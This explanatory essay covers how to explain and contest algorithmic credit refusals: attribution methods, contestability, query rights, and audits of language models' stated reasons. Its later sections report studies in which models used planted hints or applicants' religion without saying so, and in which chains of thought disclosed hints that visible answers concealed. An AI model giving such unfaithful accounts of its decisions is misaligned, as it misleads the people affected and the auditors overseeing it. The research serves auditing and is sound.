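When income and debt ratio, for example, are nearly interchangeable as features, one training run may produce a model that relies mostly on income, and another a model that relies mostly on debt ratio. A feature ranking that is faithful to both models has to change between them, so a stable ranking must be wrong about one of them or declare a tie. This proof has been checked by computer. In a survey of 77 public datasets, 68% showed this instability. Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging over at least 25 models and reporting ties.

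That remedy suits a lender that wants to know which features matter in general. The refused applicant needs to know why one particular model refused her, and an average over 25 models could hide that. The result means that even an accurate explanation of her refusal may depend on chance, because another training run could have given her a different main reason.

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) studied methods such as SHAP whose values always add up to the difference from the reference. They proved that, for models as flexible as neural networks, these values alone may predict how the estimate would respond to a small change in the input no better than guessing.

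A model whose only feature is income shows why. Income's Shapley value must then equal the whole difference between the applicant's estimate and the reference estimate, here 50 points. In one model, earning €100 more might lower her estimated risk, and in another it might raise it. As long as both models give her 60% and the reference applicant 10%, income's Shapley value is 50 points in both. The proof extends this to many features by building models that behave differently near the applicant, with differences far from her chosen so that the Shapley values match.

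The theorem describes the worst case. It assumes that the feature has more than a few possible values and that the reference data include people unlike the applicant, and it does not apply to simple linear models. But Bilodeau and colleagues also tested neural networks trained on real data, and SHAP was about as accurate as guessing at predicting whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output. LIME sometimes did better on simple tables of data. The researchers suggest instead changing the feature and running the model again, many times if necessary. In the loan case, three extra runs would reveal everything the model does.

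### From an odd explanation to a wrong decision

Even a perfectly faithful explanation describes only what the model did. In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Timo Freiesleben, Kristof Meding and Gunnar König examine what a person would have to show to get the decision reversed. They accept the lender's policy, here refusing anyone whose risk is above 40%, and distinguish four levels of contestability, starting with the strongest.

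| Level | Claim the applicant could make | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | "I would have repaid the loan" | Relevant facts that the model left out |
| Epistemic contestability | "The true risk for people with my features is not above 40%" | Incorrect data, or equally good models that disagree |
| Somewhere contestability | "The model makes a wrong decision about somebody similar to me" | A counterfactual that conflicts with a sound rule of thumb |
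| Somewhere inaccuracy | "The model's estimate is wrong for somebody similar to me" | A LIME explanation that conflicts with a sound rule of thumb |

Only the top two are about the decision in the applicant's own case. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that standard explanations, even when combined with correct intuitions about lending, reach only the bottom two.

A decision tree trained on a well-known set of German credit records refused one applicant who had asked for 1,344, but would have accepted the same person for 1,382. LIME's explanation also showed that asking for more improved this applicant's chances. Most people would expect the opposite, so the model is probably wrong somewhere. It was right in about 68% of test cases, while approving everyone would have been right in about 70%. But the mistake could be either the refusal at 1,344 or the approval at 1,382.

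A version of their counterexample shows this. A lender grants loans to people whose chance of repayment is above 50%. One applicant's true chance is 20%, and a very similar applicant's is 26%. The model overestimates both, at 40% and 52%, so the lender refuses the first and accepts the second. The first applicant can rightly complain that the lender treated two similar people differently. But the lender's error was accepting the second applicant, and correcting it would not get the first a loan.

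Rules of thumb can also be wrong. A higher income usually makes repayment more likely, but very high incomes sometimes come from unstable self-employment. A lender may treat a 17-year-old and an 18-year-old differently for a good legal reason.

This argument is convincing for errors in the estimate, but it does not cover refusals on forbidden grounds, which Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave aside. If a counterfactual shows that a woman would have got the loan if she were a man, she can object without showing anything about her true risk.

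### Evidence that should reverse the refusal

A decision is easiest to challenge when the data are wrong. If the missed payment belongs to someone else, the applicant has a low income and no missed payments, so her risk is 20% and the lender should grant the loan. She doesn't have to criticise the model, and the lender would have to argue that its own model is unreliable to resist her claim.

For this, she needs a list of the data the lender used and a new run with the correct data. She needs the new run because many errors don't change the outcome. If the lender's threshold were 15%, for example, it would still refuse her at 20%. An explanation might draw her attention to the missed payment, but the list would do that more reliably.

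The second kind of evidence is disagreement between equally good models, which researchers call *predictive multiplicity*. Suppose the lender trains 100 networks from different random starting points, all about equally accurate, and 70 would refuse the applicant while 30 would accept her. Whichever decision is correct, at least 30 of the networks are wrong about her, so a network chosen at random has at least a 30% chance of being wrong. This reasoning depends on her data being correct and on the lender having no good reason to prefer the network it chose.

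Freiesleben and colleagues treat such a split as grounds for reversing a decision. It seems a better reason for a fresh review by a person, since most of the models in this example still produce a refusal. The case for reversal is stronger when the models split almost evenly. Freiesleben and colleagues give no figures for how often such splits occur in lending, so it is hard to say how many refusals would be affected. Even if all 100 networks produced a refusal, it could be wrong, because the same false record about the applicant might have led to every result.

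The last kind is a relevant fact that the model never considered. Perhaps the missed payment is really hers, but her bank has confirmed in writing that its own computer failure caused it. The lender's data are accurate, and 60% may be the right figure for people with a low income and one missed payment, but it is probably too high for the few whose bank was at fault.

Freiesleben and colleagues support this with a proof that ideal models make no more mistakes when they use extra evidence. The proof counts every mistake equally, which fits a threshold of 50%. A lender with a 40% threshold effectively treats a default as one and a half times as costly as turning away a good customer. For that lender, extra evidence can slightly increase the number of mistakes, but it cannot increase their expected cost.

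In practice, the lender has no model that includes bank failures, so the applicant must argue that the new fact lowers her risk enough, and an employee must judge whether she is right. This favors applicants who can write a persuasive letter. But ignoring such facts is worse, particularly when the model is not very accurate or its prediction for the person is uncertain.

### Who chooses the counterfactual

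The lender could truthfully tell the applicant only that she would have got the loan with a higher income. She would not then learn about the missed payment, the one claim she could disprove.

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, set a lower standard for contestability than Freiesleben and colleagues. In their view, information makes a decision contestable if it shows a serious enough possibility of error to require a review. Evidence that justifies overturning the decision may come later, from the review.

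A counterfactual can be valuable in a discrimination case. Employers rejected Kyle Behm, a job applicant with bipolar disorder, after personality tests. A counterfactual could show that he would have got an interview with a better test result, but he would still have to show that his condition had affected the result and was irrelevant to the work. If a counterfactual shows that an applicant would have got an interview had he been white, that may be enough on its own to show discrimination.

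The difficulty is finding the right counterfactual among the many that are true. Changing only an applicant's race or only her sex might not alter a decision, while changing both would. An auditor would need 1,023 altered applications to test every combination of ten forbidden yes-or-no features. A company with something to hide could truthfully cite a harmless counterfactual, such as one about work experience. Huang and Grote therefore argue that a person may rely on any counterfactual that involves a forbidden feature, even if a smaller change would also have altered the decision.

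Counterfactuals can also show that a sound general pattern does not fit a particular person. In one invented case, a hospital's model predicts that a vegan patient is at high risk of chronic fatigue, but would not have if he ate meat. The link is reasonable because vegan diets often contain less iron. But he has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave patients with too much iron. He can make a good case that the prediction is wrong for him if he knows enough medicine to see why.

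They find counterfactuals an inefficient way to uncover incorrect data. An applicant learns of an error only if the counterfactual happens to include the feature whose value is wrong. The lender can more easily show all applicants their records and ask whether the data is correct.

### A right to query the model

The applicant could test the model herself instead of relying on the lender's choice of explanation. All three groups of researchers who wrote on this in 2026 propose allowing this in some form. Freiesleben and colleagues would let people submit a limited set of alternative inputs. Huang and Grote would add a caseworker who knows the law and the model and can suggest what to test.

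Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, gives the most detailed plan. Within 30 days of a bad decision, a person could ask for access to the version of the model that made it. They could then submit up to 50 altered applications and see the resulting scores, but not the model's formula or training data. Testing the standard protected characteristics would take 10 to 15 of those queries. The person would have grounds for an appeal if a change that ought to be irrelevant did any of the following:

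- turned a refusal into an acceptance,
- moved the person by more than 15 percentile points in the ranking,
- moved a person close to the threshold by more than 5 percentile points,
- formed part of a pattern typical of discrimination, across at least three altered applications.

In Stewart's example, a 58-year-old job applicant scores 0.42 when she needs 0.60. She changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011 and scores 0.71. The employer would then have to explain why the year matters or reconsider her application.

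The refused borrower could remove the missed payment from the model's input and see her predicted risk fall to 20%. This alone wouldn't show that anything was wrong, because a missed payment is a legitimate factor. She would also need proof that the missed payment wasn't hers, such as a correction from the credit bureau. The two together would make a complete case for granting the loan.

Stewart also analysed 168 legal disputes over algorithms from 2012 to 2025. In the disputes that had ended, people with at least some access to evidence about the system won 101 of 109, while those without it won 1 of 11. The quality of the organisation's explanation made no visible difference. This is weak support for a right to query, because lawyers tend to drop cases they cannot prove, and people with strong cases are more likely both to obtain evidence and to win. The group without access was also small,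 one researcher did all the coding, and some totals differ between the tables. Stewart accepts that the figures do not show that access causes success, and bases the proposal mainly on fairness, arguing that people should be able to present evidence before they lose.

Lenders have several reasons to object:

- **Gaming:** an applicant could learn which answers get a loan and give those next time. Huang and Grote add that people who are already well off would probably be best at this.
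- **Copying and privacy:** enough queries would let a rival reconstruct the model or infer facts about the people in its training data. A limit on queries reduces this risk, but it also makes it easier to miss the one that matters.
- **Cost:** the lender must keep old models running and answer appeals. Stewart expects this to add less than 10% to the cost of running a system, based on American credit-report disputes, which cost $5 to $10 each to handle. That estimate leaves out most of the cost of caseworkers. Training many models to measure multiplicity would be a further expense.
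- **Unequal use:** people need some idea of what to test. Professionals carry out most tests for housing discrimination in the United States, and Stewart suggests publicly funded services to do the same for algorithms.

The lender might also cheat by recognising test queries and answering them differently, much as some car makers' software detected emissions tests. Regulators would need to submit their own unannounced applications and compare the results with those from the test queries.

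A limited version still seems worthwhile for loans. Verifying the data and rerunning the model takes little effort and deals with the clearest errors. A few dozen queries reveal less to a rival than the lender might fear, especially if each applicant can make them only after being refused. Fraud detection is different, because offenders would gain more from learning what triggers an alert. For such systems, Stewart would give access only to licensed representatives.

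### Górski's case for a legal justification

Górski thinks technical explanations are the wrong thing to give consumers. In studies Górski cites, people who saw passages of text with the influential words highlighted were unsure how to interpret them. A lender that sends customers such output may formally comply with the law but give them nothing they can use, which Górski calls a "regulatory fiction".

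Górski wants lenders to give a legal justification instead. A Polish judge who consults an expert can't simply report that the expert decided the case. Górski argues that a bank that uses a score should likewise give its own reasons, setting out the facts of the case, the relevant law and contract terms, and an argument that connects them to the refusal. Similarly, European data-protection guidelines already recommend that organisations explain which categories of data they use, why those are relevant, how they build a profile, and how they use it in the decision.

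For the refused applicant, such a justification might read:

> The loan would cost €350 a month, and you declared an income of €1,400. We lend only to customers who can afford the instalments and have a reliable payment history. A credit bureau reports that you missed a payment in March. Because of your income and that missed payment together, we do not think it responsible to lend you this amount.

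She could reply that the payment was not hers, that her bank was to blame, or that a single lapse should not count so heavily. A Shapley value of 30 would not help her make any of these arguments. The lender would also find it difficult to write the last sentence if its model had relied on something it could not defend, such as her choice of web browser.

The main objection to relying on a lender's justification is that the lender can write a sensible one for a decision its model reached on other grounds. Someone should therefore check that the facts cited in the justification affected the model's estimate. Górski's criticism of technical methods is weaker here, because a reviewer can query the model without mathematics, by changing a fact and seeing whether the decision changes.

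Such checks will matter more if lenders automate the letters. Górski suggests that a language model could write them from the case file and the output of methods such as SHAP, with a layer of logical rules to limit invented facts. The rules might catch a false income figure but miss a convincing letter that gives the wrong reason. If the letter gives low income as the only reason for the refusal, a reviewer can remove the missed payment and run the lender's model again. The estimated risk falls to 20%, so low income alone would not have led to a refusal.

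## Testing the reasons a language model gives for its decisions

Suppose the lender replaces its scoring model with a language model that reads the whole application, recommends a decision and writes a sentence explaining it. For the refused applicant it writes, "We recommend refusal because of the missed payment in March." Unlike a neural network that outputs only a number, this system gives a reason every time, but the reason may have nothing to do with how the model reached its recommendation. To find out, an auditor has to change the application, run the model again, and compare the new recommendation with the one you would expect from the stated reason.

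### Why a convincing reason can be wrong

A language model writes its explanation one token at a time, as it writes everything else, and nothing in that process forces the explanation to match the calculation behind the recommendation. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) discusses why the explanation still sounds right. Developers train models to give coherent and helpful answers, and models also tend to agree with the people using them. A person comparing two explanations can tell which is more convincing but not which is closer to the calculation, so training on such ratings rewards the more convincing one. In studies the paper cites, people often found a model's explanation persuasive even when its answer was wrong.

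Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives a simple example. Researchers asked the model Claude 3.5 Haiku for the sum of 36 and 59, and it correctly answered 95. When they asked how it got there, it described the method taught in schools of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, then adding the tens. The researchers had traced the calculation by identifying patterns of activity inside the model and following how each affected the next. They found two parallel routes. One estimated that the sum was near 92, and the other worked out only its last digit from the final digits of the two numbers, 6 and 9. The model combined these results to get 95, but neither route included the carrying step it had described.

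The researchers also tested whether such patterns affected the answer. In a related example, the same last-digit pattern helped the model work out that a journal article dated from 1995. When the researchers swapped it for the pattern that adds 9 and 9, the model answered 1998.

Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations written by people, but had to develop its own way of doing arithmetic. If so, the mismatch between its explanation and its method doesn't imply an intention to deceive. Someone who reads only the explanation can't detect the mismatch, because carrying the 1 is a valid way to add. Similarly, a missed payment is a valid reason to refuse a loan, whether or not it played any part in this refusal.

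The model's explanations were sometimes accurate. When it worked out the square root of 0.64, the researchers found the intermediate step it described. When it gave the cosine of a large number, it described doing a calculation, but they found no trace of it. When they gave it a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards from the hint and invented steps that led to the suggested answer.

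Tracing of this kind is the most direct evidence about a stated reason, but it is too laborious for routine audits. In 2025, understanding the results for a prompt of a few dozen words took a few hours of human work, and the tracing captured only part of the model's calculation. A loan application may be thousands of words long. Auditors therefore rely mostly on tests that use only the model's inputs and outputs.

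### Changing a fact and checking the explanation

One well-known way to test a model's stated reasons is to plant an influence on its answer and check whether the model mentions it. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions preceded by examples in which the right answer was always (A). The models then picked (A) more often, even when it was wrong, and argued for it without mentioning the pattern. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran a similar test on reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before answering. They added hints to the questions, such as a professor's supposed opinion. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time.

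Newer models are harder to mislead with planted hints, so these tests reveal less about them. Varying facts that appear in real applications is more useful for a lender. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) automates this for seven models making loan, hiring and university admissions decisions. A language model reads 30 sample applications and suggests facts that might affect the decision. For each suggestion, it writes two versions of many applications, one with the fact and one without, and a program compares the tested model's decisions on them.

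Claude Sonnet 4 approved loan applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than otherwise identical applicants. In one pair of applications that differed only by a sentence about religion, neither of the model's explanations mentioned religion. The model refused one application, citing the applicant's debts relative to income, and approved the other, saying that good credit outweighed the same debts.

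One such pair is weak evidence, because a model that samples its words at random might have changed its recommendation anyway. Arcuschin and colleagues therefore look at all the pairs in which the decision changed. If religion had no effect, about half of those changes would favour the minority applicant. Across 2,500 applications, a gap of 3.7 points means about 93 more changes in favour than against, far more than chance would explain.

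The model cited religion in 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed. That count is lenient because it includes any response that says religion was "not a factor". The method also discards any influence that the model cites in more than 30% of these responses, so it could miss an influence that the model has but routinely denies.

An auditor should also test the reasons that the model states. *Necessary or Sufficient?* (Pawar, Ramanayake and Kemal, 2026) measures how necessary and how sufficient each factor is for the output. A factor is necessary to the extent that changing it changes the output, and sufficient to the extent that keeping it preserves the output when the other information that can be changed is removed. When a model acted as an adviser, 57.6% of its responses left out a factor that was more necessary than the least necessary one they cited, compared with 25.8% when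 it checked prompts. The stated reasons contained useful information, but they did not reliably list the factors that mattered most.

The lender's case shows why both measures are needed. Suppose the model refuses anyone with a low income or a missed payment. This applicant has both, so removing the missed payment alone doesn't change the decision, and neither does raising her income alone. An auditor who made one change at a time would conclude that neither fact mattered, although either was enough for a refusal. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) points out that a letter citing only her income is true, but if she finds a better-paid job and applies again, the lender will still refuse her because of the missed payment.

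Models also explain their decisions poorly when they match records, a task in which an error could put a stranger's missed payment in the applicant's file. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026) examines models that decide whether two records describe the same thing. Their explanations were only weakly faithful, and the factors listed as important often disagreed with the changes listed as enough to alter the result. Post-hoc methods were considerably more reliable but took much more computation. Using the model's own explanation to decide where to probe first was a compromise that needed less computation.

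### Predicting the model's other decisions

A true explanation of one decision should help people predict others. If the missed payment really led to this refusal, the model should be more willing to lend to someone with the same income and a clean record. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, turn this into a measurement. An observer sees one case and the model's answer, then predicts the model's answer to a similar case. The observer does this once without the model's explanation and once with it. The improvement is the normalized simulatability gain (NSG):

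NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

NSG is the improvement in observers' accuracy divided by the largest improvement possible. An NSG of 1 means the explanations removed every mistake, 0 means they didn't help, and a negative value means they made the predictions worse. For Qwen 3 32B, explanations raised the observers' accuracy from 71.2% to 81.4%. That is a gain of 10.3 percentage points (before rounding) out of a possible 28.8, or an NSG of about 36%.

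The team tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases. Most pairs came from public datasets on subjects such as heart disease, income and staff turnover. Each of these pairs consisted of two real records that differed in at most two features, which avoids the odd combinations that artificial edits can produce. Five other language models served as observers.

| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | NSG | Highly misleading explanations |
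|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 35.6% | 7.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% | 7.8% |

Every model's explanations helped, with NSGs from 11% to 37%. Very small models did worst, but beyond a modest size, scores showed no clear trend with size. Gemma 3 4B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, scored highest.

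Between 5% and 15% of explanations were "highly misleading", meaning that all five observers made the wrong prediction after reading them, though some observers might have been wrong without the explanation too. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving straight on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It drove on and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved. Its choice killed the men both times, although the principle it had cited implied driving on in the second case too.

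The average NSG was 43% for predicting diabetes but only 6% for moral dilemmas, where several small models' explanations made predictions worse. In the income data, misleading explanations were more common when a person's education or occupation changed, but not when race, sex or age did. Mayne and colleagues conclude that the models mostly had trouble describing how they used relevant facts, and were not hiding prejudice. This doesn't contradict the finding about religion and loans, because that effect was small and a measure of average accuracy could easily miss it.

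An explanation might also help because it is sensible, whoever wrote it. To test this, the team replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family (GPT-5 instead of Claude 4.5, for example) that had given the same answer. Observers still did better with the model's own explanation, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points of NSG. The team takes this as evidence that models have information about their own decisions that outsiders lack. It probably is, but the substitute explanations provided about nine-tenths of the benefit, even though the models that wrote them had no access to the decision. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from reasons that many models would give.

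Part of the gain in accuracy also came simply from explanations making the observers more cautious. Without an explanation, they too often expected the answer to change from one case to the next. The two strongest observers made this mistake least, and they gained only about 5 points of accuracy, compared with 11 or 12 for the others.

A lender could still use the measure on pairs of its own past applicants to find out how far it can rely on the model's explanations for lending. The result would be an average, so it would not establish whether the explanation in a particular applicant's letter is true.

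### Supplying the fact that was missing

The reason a model gives for rejecting an option is often that something is missing. A lender's model might write, for example, that an applicant provided no proof of income. An auditor can test this reason by adding the proof and running the model again.

In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, Rastogi (2026) tested the reasons six small open-weight models gave for ruling out candidates. Each model answered a question by choosing among four or six candidates, each with a short profile. It then named a candidate it had ruled out and what that candidate's profile lacked. In one case, the question was which film's director died later. Llama 3.1 8B ruled out *The Hole in the Wall* because its profile did not mention the director's death. When Rastogi added a sentence saying that the director died in 2010, the model switched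 to that film. When he instead added an irrelevant sentence about Chilean football, the model kept its original choice.

The irrelevant sentence matters, because any addition to a profile might draw the model's attention to it. Rastogi also added both sentences to the profile of a candidate that the model had not mentioned. Altogether he ran 1,264 such cases in three batches, and the results were mixed:

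- In the first batch of about 380 cases, there were 25 in which only the relevant sentence moved the choice to the rejected candidate, and 7 in which only the irrelevant one did. This difference is too large to put down to chance. But in the remaining cases, almost 350, it made no difference which sentence he added.
- In a second batch, with three other models, the figures were 10 and 6, which could easily be chance.
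- In a third batch, with the original models and six candidates, they were 32 and 15. That was not quite enough after a correction for the number of comparisons.
- The clearest result had nothing to do with the stated reason. In the third batch, the same irrelevant sentence moved the choice more often when it was in the rejected candidate's profile than in the unmentioned one's, by 36 cases to 9.

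The last result suggests that the rejected candidate was usually the runner-up, and that almost any disturbance could make the model choose it instead. An auditor who added proof of income and saw the model approve the loan might therefore wrongly conclude that the missing proof had caused the rejection. Adding an irrelevant document of the same length to another copy of the file would guard against this mistake.

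Reading the profile to check the model's stated reason is simpler and may be worth doing first. In about 32% of the specific rejections, the profile contained the fact cited as missing.

Rastogi also checked his own measuring software and found eight faults. The worst, in the program that read the models' answers, recorded a rejected option as the model's choice in 17.1% of the responses that could be checked. Another program looked for mentions of parentage by searching for "son", which it also found in "person" and "Johnson". A third counted "studied" as a mention of a death because it contains "died". He corrected three faults and estimated the effect of the others. With the faulty answer reader, he would have reported six significant effects instead of four. Most studies of this kind use similar programs or another language model to read the answers, so an auditor should ask how the researchers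 checked them.

Even a clear success would not establish whether the missing fact caused the model's original choice, as Rastogi acknowledges. A new date can change which film is the right answer, so a model that switches may just be using the new information well.

### The chain of thought and the visible answer

Reasoning models produce two texts, a chain of thought and the answer the user sees. If the lender stores both, the auditor can compare them. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, compared them for 12 open-weight models given misleading hints, some supposedly from a stolen answer key. He collected 10,506 cases in which a model gave the wrong answer the hint suggested, and searched both texts for words connected with the hint.

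In 55.4% of the cases, only the chain of thought contained such words. Both the chain of thought and the answer contained them in 32.4%, only the answer did in 0.5%, and neither did in 11.8%. The share of cases in which only the chain of thought mentioned the hint differed widely between models, at 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B and 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash.

These figures probably make the answers look more deceptive than they were. The models that most often omitted hints usually answered with a single letter, so they gave no reason that could be false. The search words included "source" and "evaluation", which can appear by chance in thousands of tokens of reasoning. Some of the wrong answers may also have been ordinary mistakes that happened to match the hint.

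Other cases are harder to excuse, such as a question about diabetic patients with urinary catheters. DeepSeek-R1's chain of thought included the fact that high blood sugar encourages bacteria, which supported the correct option. The model then gave the hinted option and justified it with a theory about diluted urine that appeared nowhere in its chain of thought. Someone who read only the answer would see a medical argument and not know that a hint was involved.

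The chain of thought is not always better evidence than the visible explanation. When Mayne and colleagues compared the two for the Qwen 3 models, the visible explanations helped observers more. The chains of thought were over five times as long, at 722 words on average, and nobody had asked the model to pick out the important factors in them. A lender's auditor should use the visible explanation to form an expectation, then search the chain of thought for influences that the explanation omits. Any such influence is worth testing, but finding none is only weak evidence that the explanation is complete, since neither text mentioned the hint in about one in eight cases in Young's study.

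Many lenders will not have the full chain of thought, because some providers release only a summary. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) warns that a summary can leave out hesitation and changes of mind, or make the reasoning look more coherent than it was.

Access to a model's reasoning may not be enough to judge it. In one study, three language models acted as a jury on analyses of security flaws in software. They saw the code, the reasoning, the answer and a reference answer, and rated each analysis as correct, partly correct or incorrect. The jury was right about one model's analyses 42% of the time, while always choosing "correct" would have scored 53%. Across the analyses of three models, the jury identified only 4 of the 34 incorrect ones. A lender that uses one language model to check another's reasoning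 should first test the checker on cases where people have established the right verdict.

### Training models to give accurate reasons

If training makes explanations convincing, it might also make them accurate. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, tried this with two models of 8 billion weights each. They inserted a word into a question, such as "secretly" before "stayed late at the office", and checked whether the answer changed. The model received a reward of 1 if its explanation mentioned the word when the word had changed the answer, or left it out when it hadn't, and 0 otherwise. The word changed the answer in exactly half of the cases, so a model that always mentioned it would receive no more reward than one that never did.

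Each model's score is the correlation between whether the word influenced its answer and whether its explanation mentioned the word, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. On new questions of the same kind, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.54 and Qwen3 8B scored 0.40. If a model mentions the word in half of its explanations, a correlation of 0.54 means it correctly mentions or omits the word about 77% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

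The researchers also trained the models only to answer yes or no when asked whether the word had changed their decision. The models became fairly good at this, but their explanations still did not mention the words that had influenced them. Detecting an influence and disclosing it seem to be separate skills, and a model may need training in both.

These results call for caution because the skill hardly carried over to other influences. After training on inserted words, Llama scored only 0.18 on hints such as a teacher's opinion, and Qwen showed no similar improvement. A lender could not assume that a model trained to disclose the effect of a missed payment would also disclose the effect of an applicant's religion. The researchers also labeled the influential words before training and did not update the labels as the model changed, so some of the improvement may have come from the model's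 decisions shifting to fit the old labels. The trained models also wrote shorter explanations, which may leave out context that a reader needs.

### Do these tests suit language models at all?

Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that existing tests of faithfulness, which check whether an explanation reflects how a model reached its decision, aren't suited to language models. Researchers developed most of these tests for simpler models, and the tests assume that similar inputs lead to similar decisions for similar reasons. A language model can give different answers to the same prompt, or change its answer because someone removed a comma. Asking for an explanation can itself affect the decision. And if a tester deletes part of the input, the model may fill the gap from what it learned in training. For example, models sometimes still label a film review as positive or negative after someone has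 removed every word that expresses a feeling.

Careful design deals with much of this. Repeated runs separate the effect of a change from random variation, and an irrelevant edit shows how sensitive the model is to edits in general. Mayne and colleagues used real records to avoid artificial inputs, and they estimated how much of the error came from inconsistent answers. For Qwen 3 32B, perfect knowledge of its most likely answers would have given an NSG of 78%, so randomness accounts for only a minority of the shortfall from 100%. On the film reviews, Herrewijnen and colleagues themselves note that if a model's answer stays the same without the words its explanation cites, that can be evidence against the explanation.

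They also argue that models have no access to the process that produces their answers. The advantage Mayne and colleagues found for models' own explanations counts against the strongest version of this claim, but it is small. All these tests measure how outputs respond to inputs, and better design cannot remove this limitation. Different calculations can produce the same outputs, just as carrying the 1 and combining two rough routes both give 95. The tests can be enough for an auditor who needs to know whether a missed payment affected a refusal, but not for a researcher who wants to know how the model calculates.

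Herrewijnen and colleagues prefer to treat a model's explanation as an argument for a person to assess. In medicine, for example, a model could present the evidence for and against each diagnosis and let the doctor choose. This works well if the person really decides. But if the lender's staff approve whatever the model recommends, the argument becomes the official reason for a decision that may have had another cause.

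### What an auditor can conclude from a stated reason

By itself, the sentence in the applicant's letter establishes only that the model wrote it. It is a useful hypothesis, and testing it costs little. Suppose the auditor runs several versions of her application through the stored model, 100 times each:

| Version of the application | Refusals in 100 runs |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 90 |
| Irrelevant sentence added | 89 |
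| Missed payment removed | 86 |
| Income raised to an ordinary level | 22 |
| Missed payment removed and income raised | 5 |
| Address moved to a richer district | 61 |

Chance could easily produce a difference of four refusals, so there is no good evidence that removing the missed payment alone would have helped her. Her income mattered far more, and the letter didn't mention it. The missed payment does affect the model's decisions, since removing it once her income is ordinary cuts refusals from 22 to 5, but the letter presents this secondary factor as the reason. The auditor also found that her address affects the result, which the lender will have to justify or correct.

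Li and colleagues propose that, for every claim about a model's reasoning, investigators should state what the claim is about, what material they examined, and which steps of the argument they tested or assumed. Here the auditor should report only how the recommendation responded to five changes, in one version of the model. She has not tested how the model calculates, and she cannot claim that it concealed anything. If the results had supported the letter, she could have reported that the missed payment made a difference in this case, but not that it was the only factor that did, because she can only test the factors she thinks of.

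The lender should run such tests before it sends the letter. Otherwise it cannot be sure that the letter describes the procedure "actually applied", as EU law requires, or the factors the lender actually considered, as American law requires.

A safer arrangement is to let a scorecard decide and use the language model only to word the letter. The model's hidden reasons then don't matter, because it didn't make the decision. The auditor can compare the letter with the scorecard's points and check that the letter includes every fact that would have led to a refusal on its own.

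## Auditing behaviour when no reason is available

Suppose the lender rents a neural network from a supplier that keeps the weights secret and gives no reasons for the network's decisions. An auditor can still compare how the network treats different groups, change one fact in an application and resubmit it, or test cases where she already knows the right answer. These tests can show that a system works badly, and sometimes for whom, but they seldom settle whether it was right to refuse a particular person.

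### Comparing approval rates

Suppose the lender approves 60% of applicants in group A and 45% in group B. Dividing the lower rate by the higher gives an impact ratio of 0.75. American agencies that enforce employment law generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination. This "four-fifths rule" is a rule of thumb for hiring, not a legal limit, but an auditor could also use it for lending.

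Part of the gap may be chance. A 95% interval gives the range of true differences that fit the data reasonably well. The usual formula is

difference ± 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂]

where p₁ and p₂ are the approval rates and n₁ and n₂ the numbers of applicants. A similar formula gives an interval for the ratio.

| Applicants in each group | Interval for the difference | Interval for the ratio |
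|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 to 29 points | 0.57 to 0.98 |
| 1,000 | 11 to 19 points | 0.69 to 0.82 |

With 100 applicants in each group, the auditor can only just rule out that the lender approves both groups equally often. With 1,000 in each, the gap is clearly real, but the true ratio of approval rates could still be just above 0.8.

Neither sample shows the cause. If people in group B have lower incomes on average, the auditor should also compare applicants with similar incomes and ask whether the lender is using income fairly.

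Approval rates are even weaker evidence about a single refusal. Suppose the whole gap is unfair, and a fair system would approve 15 more of every 100 applicants in group B. The lender now refuses 55 of every 100. A fair system would still refuse 40 of them, and the rates don't show which 15 it would approve. A refused applicant from group B has a good reason to ask for a review, but no proof that her refusal was wrong. Equal rates wouldn't prove that it was right either, because her file could include someone else's missed payment by mistake.

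### Changing one fact

Arcuschin and colleagues tested the effect of religion on loan decisions with a paired test, in which two applications differ in a single attribute. Statistics Netherlands' *Study on fair algorithms for policy-making* states the principle that the outcome should stay the same if a person's sensitive characteristic is changed, for example from a non-Western background to a Western one.

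Suppose the auditor copies 500 real loan applications and changes only the stated nationality on each copy. The lender decides differently on the original and the copy in 30 of the 500 pairs. In 24 of those it refuses only the foreign applicant, and in 6 only the citizen. If each change were equally likely to go either way, a split this uneven would occur about once in 700 tests. Differences in income can't explain it, because both applications in a pair have the same income.

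If the model always gives the same answer to the same input, a single pair of cases that differ only in nationality can show that nationality made the difference to one person's refusal.

A pass is much less informative than a failure. A model that never receives nationality will always pass, even if it relies on a postcode that largely reveals nationality. The auditor could change the postcode as well, but the lender may have a legitimate use for it, so she must decide which facts linked to nationality to change. The Dutch method is meant to resolve this by estimating causal relations from data and expert knowledge, so its results depend on those estimates being right.

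### Trying cases with known answers

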